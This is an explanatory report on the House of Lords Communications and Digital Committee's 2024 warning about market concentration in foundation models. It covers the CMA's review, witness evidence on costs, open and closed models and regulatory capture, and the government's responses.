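# The 2024 House of Lords warning about market concentration in foundation models

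## The Lords inquiry, foundation models and the competition regulator

In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee considered how the UK should respond to the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The committee warned that a few large technology firms could come to dominate the market for those systems. It asked the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy and to guard against regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving a few firms instead of the public. Its account of the market relied heavily on the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer protection regulator, which had published its first study of the subject four and a half months earlier.

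### The committee and its inquiry

The House of Lords is the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Select committees, small cross-party groups of members who investigate a subject and publish their conclusions, do much of its detailed work. The committee that ran this inquiry covers the media, digital and creative industries. It had thirteen members at the time and was chaired by Baroness Stowell of Beeston. A select committee can take evidence, make recommendations and demand a written reply from the government, but it cannot pass laws, direct regulators or oblige ministers to agree. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads UK policy on AI, was responsible for the reply in this case.

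The inquiry began on 7 July 2023, and the committee published its report on 2 February 2024. Members heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence. They also held roundtables with small and medium-sized businesses, visited Google and UCL Business, and took advice from Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford. They set out to look three years ahead, to around the start of 2027.

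The inquiry's formal subject was large language models, the kind of AI model that works with text. The committee chose them as "a comparatively contained case study" of generative AI, and its report covers jobs, security, copyright and much else. Most of the competition argument is in one chapter, "Open or closed?", and applies to foundation models, a wider class of technology.

### How firms build and sell a foundation model

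A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on large datasets and can be adapted to many tasks. In its initial report on the subject, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the CMA traced the supply chain from the inputs, through the development of the model, to the products that ordinary users see.

The most expensive input is computing power. Training takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running in parallel for days or weeks. Meta used 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 21 days to train the largest of its LLaMA models, at an estimated computing cost of about $4 million. OpenAI reportedly spent more than $100 million on GPT-4. Most developers use a cloud provider instead of building their own data centres, and the CMA counted three main providers with suitable chips: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A developer could pay the on-demand price and hope that enough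 chips were available, or commit for one or three years at a discount, sometimes after a wait of six to nine months. It could also form a partnership with the provider, which brought lower rates and priority access to chips, but only a few firms had managed to get one.

Developers also need data, which in 2023 came mostly from the public web, and engineers who know how to train very large models. These engineers were scarce, partly because hardly anyone outside the industry had access to enough chips to learn on.

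The developer then uses these to "pre-train" the model. Software works through the data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. A competitor would want the weights because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training. An optional later stage, fine-tuning, adjusts a finished model for a particular job or style of answer, and can cost almost nothing by comparison. Because Meta had already paid for LLaMA, researchers were able to turn it into the chatbots Vicuna, Alpaca and Koala for $300, $600 and $100 respectively.

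The developer can then keep the model for its own products, sell access through an interface that charges by the amount of text processed, or publish the weights. Other firms build on whatever is available. The language app Duolingo, for instance, used GPT-4 for a feature that explains a learner's mistakes. Boston Consulting Group estimates cited by the CMA help explain why most firms buy rather than build. They put the cost of a new cutting-edge model at $50 million to $90 million or more, and the cost of adapting an existing one for a related task at $10,000 to $100,000.

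Each answer a model gives also uses computing power, so a foundation model, unlike many digital services, has a real cost per use. Some of that money goes to whoever owns the data centres. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that cloud companies receive about 10–20% of revenue from generative AI services.

A firm that owns several of these layers is vertically integrated, as Google was in 2023. It made its own AI chips, ran its own data centres and cloud business, trained the PaLM 2 model and used that model in its Bard chatbot. Anthropic trained a competing model, Claude, and offered a competing chatbot, but it rented computing power from Google, which had also invested in it. Google therefore stood to gain from Anthropic's success as its supplier and shareholder, but to lose from it as the maker of Bard. The CMA accepted that vertical integration can make firms more efficient,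 but it worried about what an integrated firm might do if it stood to lose more than it gained from a competitor's success.

Companies can also link layers through long partnerships and strategic investments, which the CMA treated as an alternative to outright acquisition. Its main example was Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and put OpenAI's models into its own products, while the two companies remained separate.

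### Open-access and closed models

Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own product or interface. They don't have the weights, so they cannot inspect the model closely, run it on their own machines or keep using it if the developer changes the terms. With an open-access model, they can download the weights, and sometimes the code and training data, and adapt the model. The committee chose the phrase "open access" because people disagree about what counts as "open source". That disagreement continues, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, had to distinguish in *Two Loops* (2026) between fully open-source models, whose developers release code, training data and weights, and open-weight models, whose developers release only the weights. Most of the models it called open were open-weight.

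A downloaded model also comes with a licence. Meta allowed only research use of the original LLaMA. It opened LLaMA 2 to commercial users in July 2023, but not to companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which in practice means its largest rivals. Developers also have no obligation to publish the next version. Building on an open-access model therefore reduces a business's dependence on the developer but does not remove it.

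Open-access models were generally less capable than closed ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the best version of LLaMA 2 scored 68.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to figures the CMA compiled from the developers' own papers. The committee likewise associated closed models with the most advanced capabilities, and open-access ones with lower cost and more room for outsiders to experiment. It also noted that once people have downloaded a harmful open-access model, the developer has few ways to recall or fix it.

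### Concentration, market power and abuse

Market concentration means that a few firms hold most of a market. Market power is a firm's ability to charge more, or offer less, than it could if its customers had better alternatives. The two often occur together, but not always. Suppose three firms sell nearly all access to advanced models, and a customer can switch between them in an afternoon by changing a few lines of code. That market is highly concentrated, yet none of the three could raise its prices much on its own. The real market in 2023 was somewhat like this. According to evidence the CMA collected, businesses that bought access to models could switch supplier fairly easily and try several before committing.

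A firm can have power even over a market with many competitors if it controls something they all need. The CMA listed 160 foundation models from dozens of organisations, but many of those organisations depended on the same few cloud providers, and Nvidia was the main supplier of the chips.

A firm abuses its market power when it uses that power to exclude rivals or exploit customers. One of the CMA's hypothetical cases was a model provider that restricts access to its model to weaken companies competing with its own products. Another was tying, where a firm supplies a new AI service only with an existing product.

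Under UK competition law, a firm may be large, or even dominant, without doing anything wrong, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine it for abusing a dominant position. The CMA can also intervene when a merger would substantially lessen competition, and it can investigate a whole market that is working badly even if nobody has broken a rule. The bill that became the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, then still before Parliament, added a further test based on "substantial and entrenched market power". Evidence that a few firms lead in foundation models would not be enough to meet that test.

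### The CMA's initial report

The CMA opened its review on 4 May 2023, after the government's AI white paper that March had asked regulators to consider how they would support the development of AI. In the launch document for *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, and its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, said that the internet and the smartphone had each set off a burst of new companies, and that without the right conditions such a burst could give way to concentrated market power. They wanted to look at the foundation model market before that happened. The review covered competition between developers, the effect of foundation models on other markets, and consumer protection. It left out copyright, data protection and any detailed assessment of the supply of advanced chips, the part of the chain where one company was furthest ahead.

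The CMA's staff engaged with over 70 developers, business users, academics and other organisations, and it published its report on 18 September 2023. It could not yet tell which models led the market because it had found no systematic information on usage, user numbers or revenue. Nor had it formally defined a market, which usually comes before any calculation of shares. The list of 160 models doesn't show which ones led the market either, because many were proofs of concept that might never earn anything. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind accounted for 51 of the models, almost a third.

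The CMA set out open questions and described how the market might develop depending on the answers. One important question was whether models would keep getting larger. Developers had seen performance improve steadily with size, data and computing power, and if that continued, the cost could leave only a handful of firms able to compete. But engineers were also finding ways to shrink models and to train small ones to imitate large ones. Vicuna's developers claimed to have reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality with $300 of fine-tuning, although the CMA noted that there was no agreed way to measure this. Another question was whether customers would need the best model. Sorting customer reviews, for example, does not require a frontier system, and if enough work is like that, cheaper models can hold down the price of expensive ones.

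Data was another uncertainty. Researchers had estimated that developers might run out of high-quality public text within three years, which would give an advantage to firms with large private collections. Some people had suggested that YouTube could give Google such an advantage, though the CMA described this as speculative. User feedback might also favour early leaders because it helps to train the next model, but staff had to review it by hand, which limited how much a developer could use. New companies were also still attracting investment, and the French company Mistral raised $113 million when it was four weeks old.

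Because the evidence was mixed, the CMA declined to say how likely the markets for AI products were to become concentrated. It was firmer about what would worry it, above all undue restrictions on access to data or computing power.

Alongside the report it put forward seven principles, which the CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers* set out as follows:

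- Accountability: developers and deployers answer for what their models tell consumers.
- Access: developers can get the key inputs without unnecessary restrictions.
- Diversity: a range of business models survives, including both open and closed.
- Choice: businesses have enough options to decide how they use foundation models.
- Flexibility: they can switch between models or use several.
- Fair dealing: firms do not engage in anti-competitive conduct such as tying, bundling or favouring their own products.
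- Transparency: consumers and businesses learn about the risks and limits of what a model produces.

The principles were guidance and created no new legal duties. Cardell said the CMA hoped to work with firms but was "ready to intervene where necessary". She also said there was a real risk that AI could end up "dominated by a few players who exert market power".

The Lords committee used the CMA's diagrams of how firms build and release a model and of vertical integration. It also quoted the CMA's view that good outcomes would require "a range of models pushing at the frontier", both open-source and closed-source. That quotation comes from the short version of the CMA's report. The full version is slightly weaker, saying that the market is "more likely" to go well if firms can choose from a range that includes open models, closed models and models at the frontier. On that reading, open-access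 models need to be available and good enough to compete, but they need not match the best.

The larger difference was in tone. In its chapter on future trends, the committee agreed with the CMA that the level of competition "remains uncertain", but in its executive summary it described the risk of concentrated market power and regulatory capture as "real and growing".

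## Why the committee thought a few firms could dominate

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee applied its strongest words, "real and growing", to different risks in different parts of its report. In the chapter on open and closed models, it used them only about regulatory capture. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), a news item for technology lawyers, used them in the same way. In the executive summary, the committee named market power and regulatory capture in one sentence and called "the risk" real and growing in the next, so the warning there covered both.

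Elsewhere in the report, the committee was more careful about likelihood. It thought it "highly likely" that openly available models would spread, but only "plausible" that a few very large models would power a great many smaller ones. It wrote that it had "heard concerns" about entrenched market power, but did not present this as a finding. The chapters therefore support a weaker claim than the summary does, which is that a few firms could come to dominate, with serious consequences, but nobody knew how likely that was.

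The committee argued that the best models would cost too much for most newcomers, that early leaders would be hard to dislodge, that many smaller models would depend on a few large ones, and that the top firms would help write the rules.

### The cost of reaching the frontier

Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, told the committee that developing a state-of-the-art model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion within three years. The committee added that infrastructure could raise the cost substantially. At the inquiry's first hearing, on 12 September 2023, Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the UK company Stability AI, called GPT-4's cost of around $100 million "an insurmountable barrier to entry" (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, said at the same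 hearing that investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had grown from $20 million to $20 billion in a decade.

Epoch's range was reasonable given the trend its own researchers later measured. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) reports this trend for the largest AI models. At that rate, the successor to a $100 million model would cost about $2.3 billion three years later. This is only a rough estimate, because Brooks's figure for GPT-4 covered development as well as training.

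The final training run is also a small part of what a leading developer spends. CIO's *Final training of AI models is a fraction of their total cost* (2026) reported Epoch's estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion research and development spending went on final training runs. Most of the rest went on scaling, synthetic data and basic research. Disclosures by the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai suggested that OpenAI was not unusual. A newcomer that raised enough money for one big training run would therefore still be far behind.

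I'd be wrong to read those figures only one way, however, since they also help followers.

If most of the money is spent finding out what works, a firm that can copy the results avoids most of the cost. CIO linked the figures to AI companies' worries about their intellectual property.

High costs are a strong reason to expect a few firms to dominate the most advanced models, but a much weaker one for less advanced models, because matching an older model can become cheaper even as the newest one becomes more expensive. Hogarth said that GPT-3 had been the only model of its size when OpenAI trained it, and that by September 2023 there must have been more than 100. He expected about ten models on GPT-4's scale by mid-2024. Brooks mentioned an open language model, released the week before, that he said rivalled GPT-3.5. The government of Abu Dhabi had paid for it, so even very high costs do not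 limit the field to technology companies.

### Early leaders and earlier technologies

Brooks told the committee that people had lived for 20 years with "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". He saw a serious risk of the same concentration in AI, and the committee repeated the line in its report. Stability AI had an interest in this argument because it released open-access models, which Brooks wanted the government to support.

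His comparison is weaker than it sounds, because some of those markets concentrated for reasons that don't apply to AI. People join a social network because their friends are already on it, but a business that buys access to a language model gains much less from other businesses buying the same one. The CMA had also found that such customers could switch fairly easily.

Hogarth described a "rich get richer" effect that fits AI better. A developer raises the money to train the leading model, the model attracts users, and their business brings in more money for the next one. This can happen even if every customer is free to leave, but it breaks down if enough of them choose a cheaper model over the best one.

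Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, took a more hopeful lesson from the history of the internet. He said open-source software had allowed Google to compete with Microsoft, and that large technology firms now wanted closed ecosystems to avoid being disrupted in turn. Lawrence's chair is named after DeepMind and he had worked on machine learning at Amazon, but he told the committee he was speaking independently, and his argument did not flatter either company. However, Google went on to become Brooks's "one search engine", so open-source software helped a challenger enter the market but did not keep the market open afterwards.

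The committee acknowledged that many leading AI labs had started outside the big technology firms, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. But it saw signs of consolidation since then, citing the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. It associated the most advanced models with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those three developers still lead in late 2026, which is some evidence that early leaders are hard to dislodge.

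It is less clear that this amounts to domination by big technology firms. At the time of the inquiry, OpenAI relied on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Google and Amazon, but both labs also competed with their backers. Neither the number of leading labs nor the number of backers is therefore a reliable measure of how concentrated the market was.

Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, saw "tremendous competition" from large and small companies, according to the *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 21 November. Google had an interest in describing the market that way. Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, later took the opposite view, describing "a trend towards consolidation at the cutting edge of the market" in a letter reported by the technology news site DIGIT.

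### Small models on top of large ones

The committee's third worry was dependence. If thousands of smaller models are built on a few large ones, the developers of the large models can influence products they do not make, and they have more influence if the base model is closed.

The same chapter contains much of the case against the idea that a few firms would dominate. The committee expected smaller models to become attractive alternatives with much lower computing costs, and thought some might run on a smartphone. Brooks said that most uses across the economy would not need "a DeepMind-style model", and that businesses could build small ones in-house and keep their data to themselves. His company had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 within days of its release. For a time the result was the highest-performing open language model available, he said, and people downloaded it about 300,000 times in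 a month.

That example supports the committee's view as well as Brooks's, since Stability AI could work so quickly only because Meta had already trained the base model. So does a leaked memo in which a Google employee argued that the company had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop open-source developers from catching up. OpenUK (2024), which represents the UK's open technology sector, cited the memo in its written evidence but noted that it was one employee's opinion. Outsiders had made rapid progress after Meta's first LLaMA model leaked, but OpenUK itself described that model as the "hugely expensive" piece they had been missing.

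Small models can also come from the same few companies as large ones. Ghahramani said Google DeepMind thought in terms of families of models, from ones small enough for a phone to ones that needed big servers, because using the largest models for everything was expensive and impractical. It had also made a specialised medical model, Med-PaLM 2. A customer might therefore have many more models to choose from but not many more suppliers.

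OpenUK warned that a developer whose licence contained commercial restrictions might gain long-term control over the businesses that built on its model. For this reason, it described Llama 2 as "open innovation" rather than open source, even though it had partnered with Meta on the release and had some interest in presenting the model well.

However, a high share of use does not always bring control. Brooks told the committee that, by some estimates, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion accounted for about 80% of the world's AI-generated images, but it was an open-access model.

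The committee predicted that open-access models would spread but would probably not overtake the best closed ones within three years. That prediction has been correct so far. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind, which makes them an alternative for many customers but not for those who need the most capable system.

### How size could turn into favourable rules

The committee described two main ways regulatory capture might happen. Large firms might lobby for rules that suited them, or officials who lacked technical knowledge might come to rely on a small group of private-sector experts. The second can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because officials can absorb the assumptions of the people who explain the technology to them.

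There was good evidence that the government was short of expertise. Hogarth said that when he arrived at DSIT he found one researcher with a machine learning background, who had left a PhD to advise the Secretary of State. Eleven weeks later the taskforce had ten people with expertise in advanced AI, and it was trying to recruit from a field where private employers offered ten times the pay. Hogarth did not think the government could leave companies "marking their own homework" on safety. The committee also cited reports that big technology firms were funding the salaries of US congressional staff who worked on AI.

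The evidence about lobbying was more mixed, partly because many of those who warned about it were also lobbying. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, told the committee that large AI businesses must not be allowed to use speculative claims about risk to form a "government-protected cartel". Venture capital firms make money when young companies grow, and this one also objected to regulation more broadly. Fortune (2023) reported that its co-founder, Marc Andreessen, had dismissed fears about AI as an irrational "moral panic" and called for much faster development. In its *written evidence on Large Language Models*, the firm also argued that overbearing rules could hand leadership to China, and that academics could not contribute meaningfully to developing large models without open-source ones.

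Lawrence, who had less to gain, also warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". The Open Markets Institute feared that large firms would convert their "economic heft into regulatory influence" and distract policymakers with remote risks.

An exchange between Microsoft and Meta in the *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 14 November gave the clearest example of how a rule might favour large firms. Owen Larter of Microsoft wanted a licensing regime for highly capable future models. Under it, developers would have to test a model thoroughly before release and protect it from theft. Operators of the supercomputers used to train and run such models would also need licences.

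Rob Sherman of Meta replied that a large company such as Microsoft or Meta could cope with advance approval, but smaller ones would struggle with the overhead, which would limit competition. He preferred a system in which developers assessed their own models against agreed standards and documented the results for a regulator to check. Baroness Harding, a committee member, compared this to auditing company accounts.

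Both companies took positions that suited them. Microsoft ran a large cloud business and could afford a licence far more easily than a start-up. Meta released its models openly, which stricter approval would have made harder. Sherman admitted that openness was "not only altruistic", because outside developers improved Meta's technology and better creative tools encouraged people to use its platforms. Still, his point about the cost of licensing does not depend on Meta's motives, and he conceded that Meta could manage a licensing regime.

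Smaller companies made similar arguments. In the *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 8 November, Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai said that if testing before release became too onerous, only a few developers could afford it. Jonas Andrulis, founder of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, told the later hearing with Google DeepMind that European companies were already diverting creative energy from innovation to compliance. Neither company was neutral, since Mozilla.ai favoured open source and Aleph Alpha was trying to compete with much larger American firms.

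On 8 November, Baroness Harding asked witnesses how worried the committee should be that the arguments for both closed and open models were entirely self-serving. Both camps had organised. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic led the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta and IBM backed the AI Alliance, which promoted open science. Regulatory capture by the open-model camp might take the form of exemptions for open-access models that the safety evidence did not justify.

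In its discussion of regulatory capture, the committee had a believable account of how capture might happen and good evidence that officials depended on outside expertise. That is enough to call the risk real, although the committee did not identify any UK rule that a large AI developer had already turned to its advantage. The evidence that the risk was growing came mainly from closer ties between government and industry, which the committee also wanted to encourage because the government needed the expertise.

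### The security case against unrestricted release

Microsoft and Google told the committee that they generally supported open-access technology but that powerful models needed more guardrails. Larter worried that someone might use a future model to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Ghahramani said developers had good reasons to be cautious about which models they released, and could give regulators and others access through an interface instead. These arguments suited companies that sold access to closed models, though they may still be sound.

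Hogarth, who was not selling a model, made much the same case. He had invested in AI companies but told the committee he had divested holdings that conflicted with his government role. He had also once sued Ticketmaster for anti-competitive behaviour. He disliked the secrecy of closed models and worried about their effect on competition, but he said a closed system gave governments something closer to an "off switch". People had already adapted open image models to generate child sexual abuse material.

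Open access does not guarantee that anyone will fix a known problem. Adriano Koshiyama of Holistic AI, a company whose clients included technology vendors, gave the example of facial recognition models that anyone could download. Researchers had found racial and gender bias in them, but people were still using the uncorrected versions. The seller of a closed system could at least pay for independent testing and accept liability if something went wrong.

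Brooks accepted part of this. He expected developers of the largest models to have to pass robust evaluations, perhaps before release. The two sides were therefore closer on future frontier models than their slogans suggested. They disagreed more about which models were dangerous enough to need such checks, and about how much a small developer should have to spend to prove that its model did not need them.

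The committee also saw a security risk in a market dominated by closed models. Many organisations could end up relying on the same few systems, and a fault in one could affect every service built on it.

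## What the committee recommended and how ministers answered

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's recommendations on competition were mostly about how the government should write AI policy, hire experts and pay for computers. Ministers could have carried out most of them without legislation. Although the committee had warned about entrenched market power, it did not propose new legal powers, changes to merger law, a duty on cloud companies to share their chips, or a remedy for any particular market.

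### An explicit objective

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote, "The Government should make market competition an explicit policy objective." It added that ministers need not back open models over closed ones, or the reverse, but should make sure regulation did not stifle low-risk providers of open-access models.

The recommendation's wording came almost directly from a witness, Ben Brooks of Stability AI, who had asked for "open innovation and competition in AI" to become "an explicit policy objective". The committee dropped "open innovation" and said it was not taking sides, which removed much of the advantage to Stability AI as a developer of open-access models. Even so, open-access developers were the only group the recommendation singled out for protection.

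Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, explained what would make an objective "explicit" in practice, which the report had not done, in a letter of 2 May 2024 to Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. Stowell (2024) wanted competition "embedded within the design and review process for new policies and standards", with structured criticism from inside and outside government. A ministerial statement in favour of competition would not be enough. For example, officials designing a safety test for advanced models would have to estimate what it would cost a company with 20 employees as well as one with 20,000. Someone would have to challenge their estimate, and the officials would have to review it once the test was in use.

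The committee also asked the government to work with the CMA to "keep the state of competition in foundation models under close review". This request was much easier to satisfy because it set no timetable and no level of concentration that should prompt action. Almost any regular contact between the department and the regulator would meet it.

### Safeguards against capture

The committee had asked Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, what his department was doing about regulatory capture. He spoke about removing barriers for smaller companies but did not suggest that the department would strengthen its own governance.

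The committee recommended "enhanced governance measures in DSIT and regulators" for internal policy work, dealings with industry and decisions to commission outside advice. It suggested measuring how new policies and standards affect competition, and using red teams to attack proposals as an opponent would. It also suggested that officials receive more technical training and that the government publish draft technical standards and benchmarks for consultation.

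The committee offered these measures as options, so a government could accept the recommendation and choose only the easiest. Training makes officials less reliant on company experts, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has changed a decision. Competition metrics would leave a record that outsiders could check. Consultation on draft benchmarks would help because a rival's engineers may notice that a benchmark favours one company's technology even if officials do not.

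### Ian Hogarth's investments

The committee made a separate recommendation about conflicts of interest after looking at the appointment of Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur. DSIT announced on 18 June 2023 that he would lead its taskforce on foundation models, which later became the AI Safety Institute. He and his investment platform had invested extensively in businesses directly connected with the taskforce's policy area.

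DSIT said that Hogarth had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies building foundation models or tools to make them safe, and that it was putting mitigations in place from the start of his role. However, it set no deadline for confirming publicly that the process was complete and gave little information about the mitigations. Stowell wrote to Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, in September and November 2023. The committee also raised the matter with Hogarth in public and with Munby in private.

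The committee saw no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the government's later turn towards AI safety, and commended him for taking a public role at a financial cost. Members were reassured that the government took such conflicts of interest seriously, but objected that the public could not check this. They recommended that the government disclose the types of mitigation for people in high-profile AI roles, and confirm within six months of an appointment that the mitigations were complete. For Hogarth, that deadline would have fallen in December 2023.

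Disclosure only covers financial interests. Someone who has sold every share can still see AI the way former industry colleagues do, so the committee also wanted red teams and outside criticism.

### Computing power and a sovereign model

Two recommendations from the committee's chapter on AI strategy were also relevant to competition. In one, the committee said that DSIT and UK Research and Innovation, which distributes public research funding, must give researchers and small and medium-sized businesses access to high-end computing facilities "on fair terms". The government had announced £900 million for such facilities in March 2023 and another £500 million that November. Microsoft alone was investing £2.5 billion in UK data centres over three years. Jeremy Silver, who ran the technology accelerator Digital Catapult, thought the government could not match spending on that scale but could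 get more from its own machines by opening them to smaller companies.

The committee also wanted incentives for private investment in computing power, which could work against its competition aims. If most of the money came from companies that already ran large cloud businesses, the UK would have more computing power but perhaps no additional companies selling it.

The other recommendation was to explore "the options for and feasibility of acquiring a sovereign LLM capability", meaning a large language model under enough UK control that public services would not depend on a foreign supplier's terms. The committee rejected buying a finished commercial model, which would be quick and cheap but would give the government little oversight and leave it dependent on the seller. It also rejected building a model from scratch, because that would require high-risk research that it thought government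 was poorly suited to do.

The committee preferred that the government commission an outside developer to build a model to government standards, which departments could then run under licence on secure public infrastructure. Epoch estimated that building and maintaining the infrastructure for a large language model would cost $300–600 million. Renting enough computing power to train one might cost $40–100 million.

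A commissioned model would give departments an alternative if a supplier raised its prices or withdrew a product. It would help private businesses less unless they could use it too, and the contract might go to one of the companies that already led the market. Camrose told the committee that he could see the advantages "in principle" but would wait for more evidence.

### The exchange of spring 2024

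Donelan sent the government's response on 17 April 2024. *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (UK government, 2024) is officially recorded as published on 2 May, the same day as Stowell's letter. Donelan (2024) devoted three paragraphs to the committee's seven conclusions and recommendations on open models, competition, capture and conflicts of interest.

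On competition, she relied on the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, which was then before Parliament and would let the CMA set conduct rules for powerful technology firms. She also cited the CMA's initial review of foundation models and promised to keep working with the regulator. She did not mention the update that the CMA published six days earlier, on 11 April.

The bill would help the CMA deal with firms that already had market power, but it did not address the committee's main request, which was that ministers avoid adding to that power through their own rules. Even with a strong competition regulator, a government could add to that power by introducing a licensing scheme that only large companies can afford.

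Donelan was more forthcoming about open-access models. She agreed that open-source AI would promote competition and promised that measures on the risks of highly capable models would be "nuanced, targeted and designed to avoid or minimise negative impacts" on valuable open-source work. She came close to accepting the committee's request not to stifle low-risk developers.

Donelan was less specific about regulatory capture. Everyone joining the AI Safety Institute's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, which officials handled through a process that DSIT's permanent secretary had agreed. She did not promise to publish the mitigations or to meet the six-month deadline. She pointed to £10 million to prepare and train regulators, which partly answered the concern about officials' technical knowledge.

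On computing power, she listed £300 million for two public supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, and £500 million for expansion, which she said was meant for businesses as well as researchers. She also cited the Microsoft investment and a $1 billion Google data centre. She did not explain what terms a small company would get.

Donelan turned down a sovereign model "at this stage", describing the market as immature and fast-changing and the infrastructure costs as "not insignificant". The government would instead improve open-access models for its own use. Her answer was reasonable on cost, since an expensive model might soon have become outdated. But she assessed whether the government should "develop" a model, and did not discuss the committee's preferred option of commissioning one.

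Stowell found more common ground in the response than in the government's first comment to the media, that it did "not accept" the committee's findings. She repeated her request for an explicit competition objective and was "disappointed" that the government had still not publicly committed to stronger safeguards against capture. She wrote that declarations of interest were not enough, because even an unfounded perception of closeness between policymakers and technology leaders could damage public trust.

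On 16 May, Donelan (2024) gave the government's best answer. She wrote that promoting competition and innovation in digital markets was already a core objective of its Plan for Digital Regulation. The government had also said that before legislating on AI it would need to consider whether new measures would "unduly dampen innovation and competition". It was talking to OpenUK, Mozilla and GitHub about how to limit the effect of any new rules on open-source developers.

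This met part of the request. Digital markets include the market for foundation models, so the government had a written competition objective that covered foundation models. The promise to consider competition before legislating also loosely matched the check Stowell wanted at the design stage.

However, she had asked for the same check on policies and standards, and much of the UK's approach to AI at the time relied on guidance and voluntary commitments. Donelan did not describe a later review of how rules had affected competition, or say who would challenge officials' judgement. The three organisations Donelan named could provide useful outside criticism, but all had a stake in open-source software. The plan dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, so its competition objective was not a response to the committee's concerns about foundation models.

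Donelan also argued that the government had become less dependent on outside experts because it had hired its own. The AI Safety Institute had recruited people with experience at leading AI companies. Their presence would make it harder for a company to mislead officials about the technology, but would not necessarily protect against groupthink, because many of them came from the same small industry. The institute was "not a regulator" and could not make rules, but it could influence them through the "foundational insights to our governance regime" it was going to provide.

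### The same request to a Labour government

Labour won the general election in July 2024, and the House of Lords debated the committee's report on 21 November. According to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell again asked the government to make open competition an explicit objective for AI. She expected most of the economic benefit to come from products built on foundation models, and feared that the largest companies could "throttle" the businesses making those products.

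She also objected that the new Secretary of State had advocated treating technology companies like nation states. She asked for an assurance that ministers would "deter bad behaviour by big tech companies, not defer to it".

Lord Vallance, the science minister, agreed in the same debate that innovation "requires fair and open competition", according to Hansard. Like Donelan, he pointed to the digital markets legislation, which had become law in May. He mentioned the CMA's work on foundation models "last year", which again left out its April 2024 update. He did not say whether competition would become an explicit objective of AI policy or respond to Stowell's remark about deterring big technology companies.

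Vallance was clearer about whom new rules would cover. Stowell had asked him to confine safety tests to the largest and riskiest models so that the tests would not hold back new companies. He said that a planned AI bill would apply only to the "small number of developers" of the most far-reaching models. That would have limited the burden on smaller firms, but the bill had not arrived by May 2026. SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) found no single AI bill in that month's legislative programme. Ministers therefore have not had to show how they would protect competition while writing a major AI safety law.

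There was more progress on conflicts of interest. Stowell welcomed DSIT's decision to publish those of key senior figures, a large part of what the committee had wanted after the Hogarth case.

She criticised Labour for cancelling investment in a large supercomputer in Edinburgh. Vallance replied that such machines were different from the computers needed for AI. He said the Bristol and Cambridge facilities would expand the UK's capacity thirtyfold, and that Isambard-AI would have more than 5,500 Nvidia chips. Isambard-AI opened in July 2025. Public machines like it can make researchers less dependent on the big cloud companies, though it still depended on Nvidia, the dominant chip supplier.

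Lord Knight, a Labour member who joined the committee after it finished the report, questioned whether the UK had already "missed the boat" on frontier language models. He suggested the UK might do better to use its public data and skills to build on existing models, though he supported looking into a sovereign model for public services. Vallance called the idea of building models on trusted UK data "crucial" but did not commit the government to building one.

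Ministers later used "sovereign" in a broader sense. The AI opportunities action plan of January 2025 proposed a unit, UK Sovereign AI, that would work with private companies to give the country a larger stake in advanced AI. The government later allocated up to £500 million to the unit. Supporting new UK companies could increase competition in a way that a model for civil servants would not, but a stake in a successful company does not guarantee public services a model they control.

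### Growth and the direction of the CMA

Labour ministers also tried to change how the CMA worked. Marcus Bokkerink, who chaired it during its first study of foundation models, left in January 2025, and the government appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, as interim chair. Amazon was one of the three main cloud providers in that study and an investor in Anthropic. Gurr's background was the kind of connection that worried the committee, but it is not evidence that he favoured Amazon.

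Four months later, the UK government issued its *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025), which set out the priorities that ministers expected the regulator to take into account. Ministers called growth their "overriding national priority". They wanted the CMA to consider putting "pro-growth and pro-investment interventions" first where it could choose what to investigate or which remedies to use. They also told it to focus on harms that particularly affected the UK and to avoid duplicating effective action by foreign regulators.

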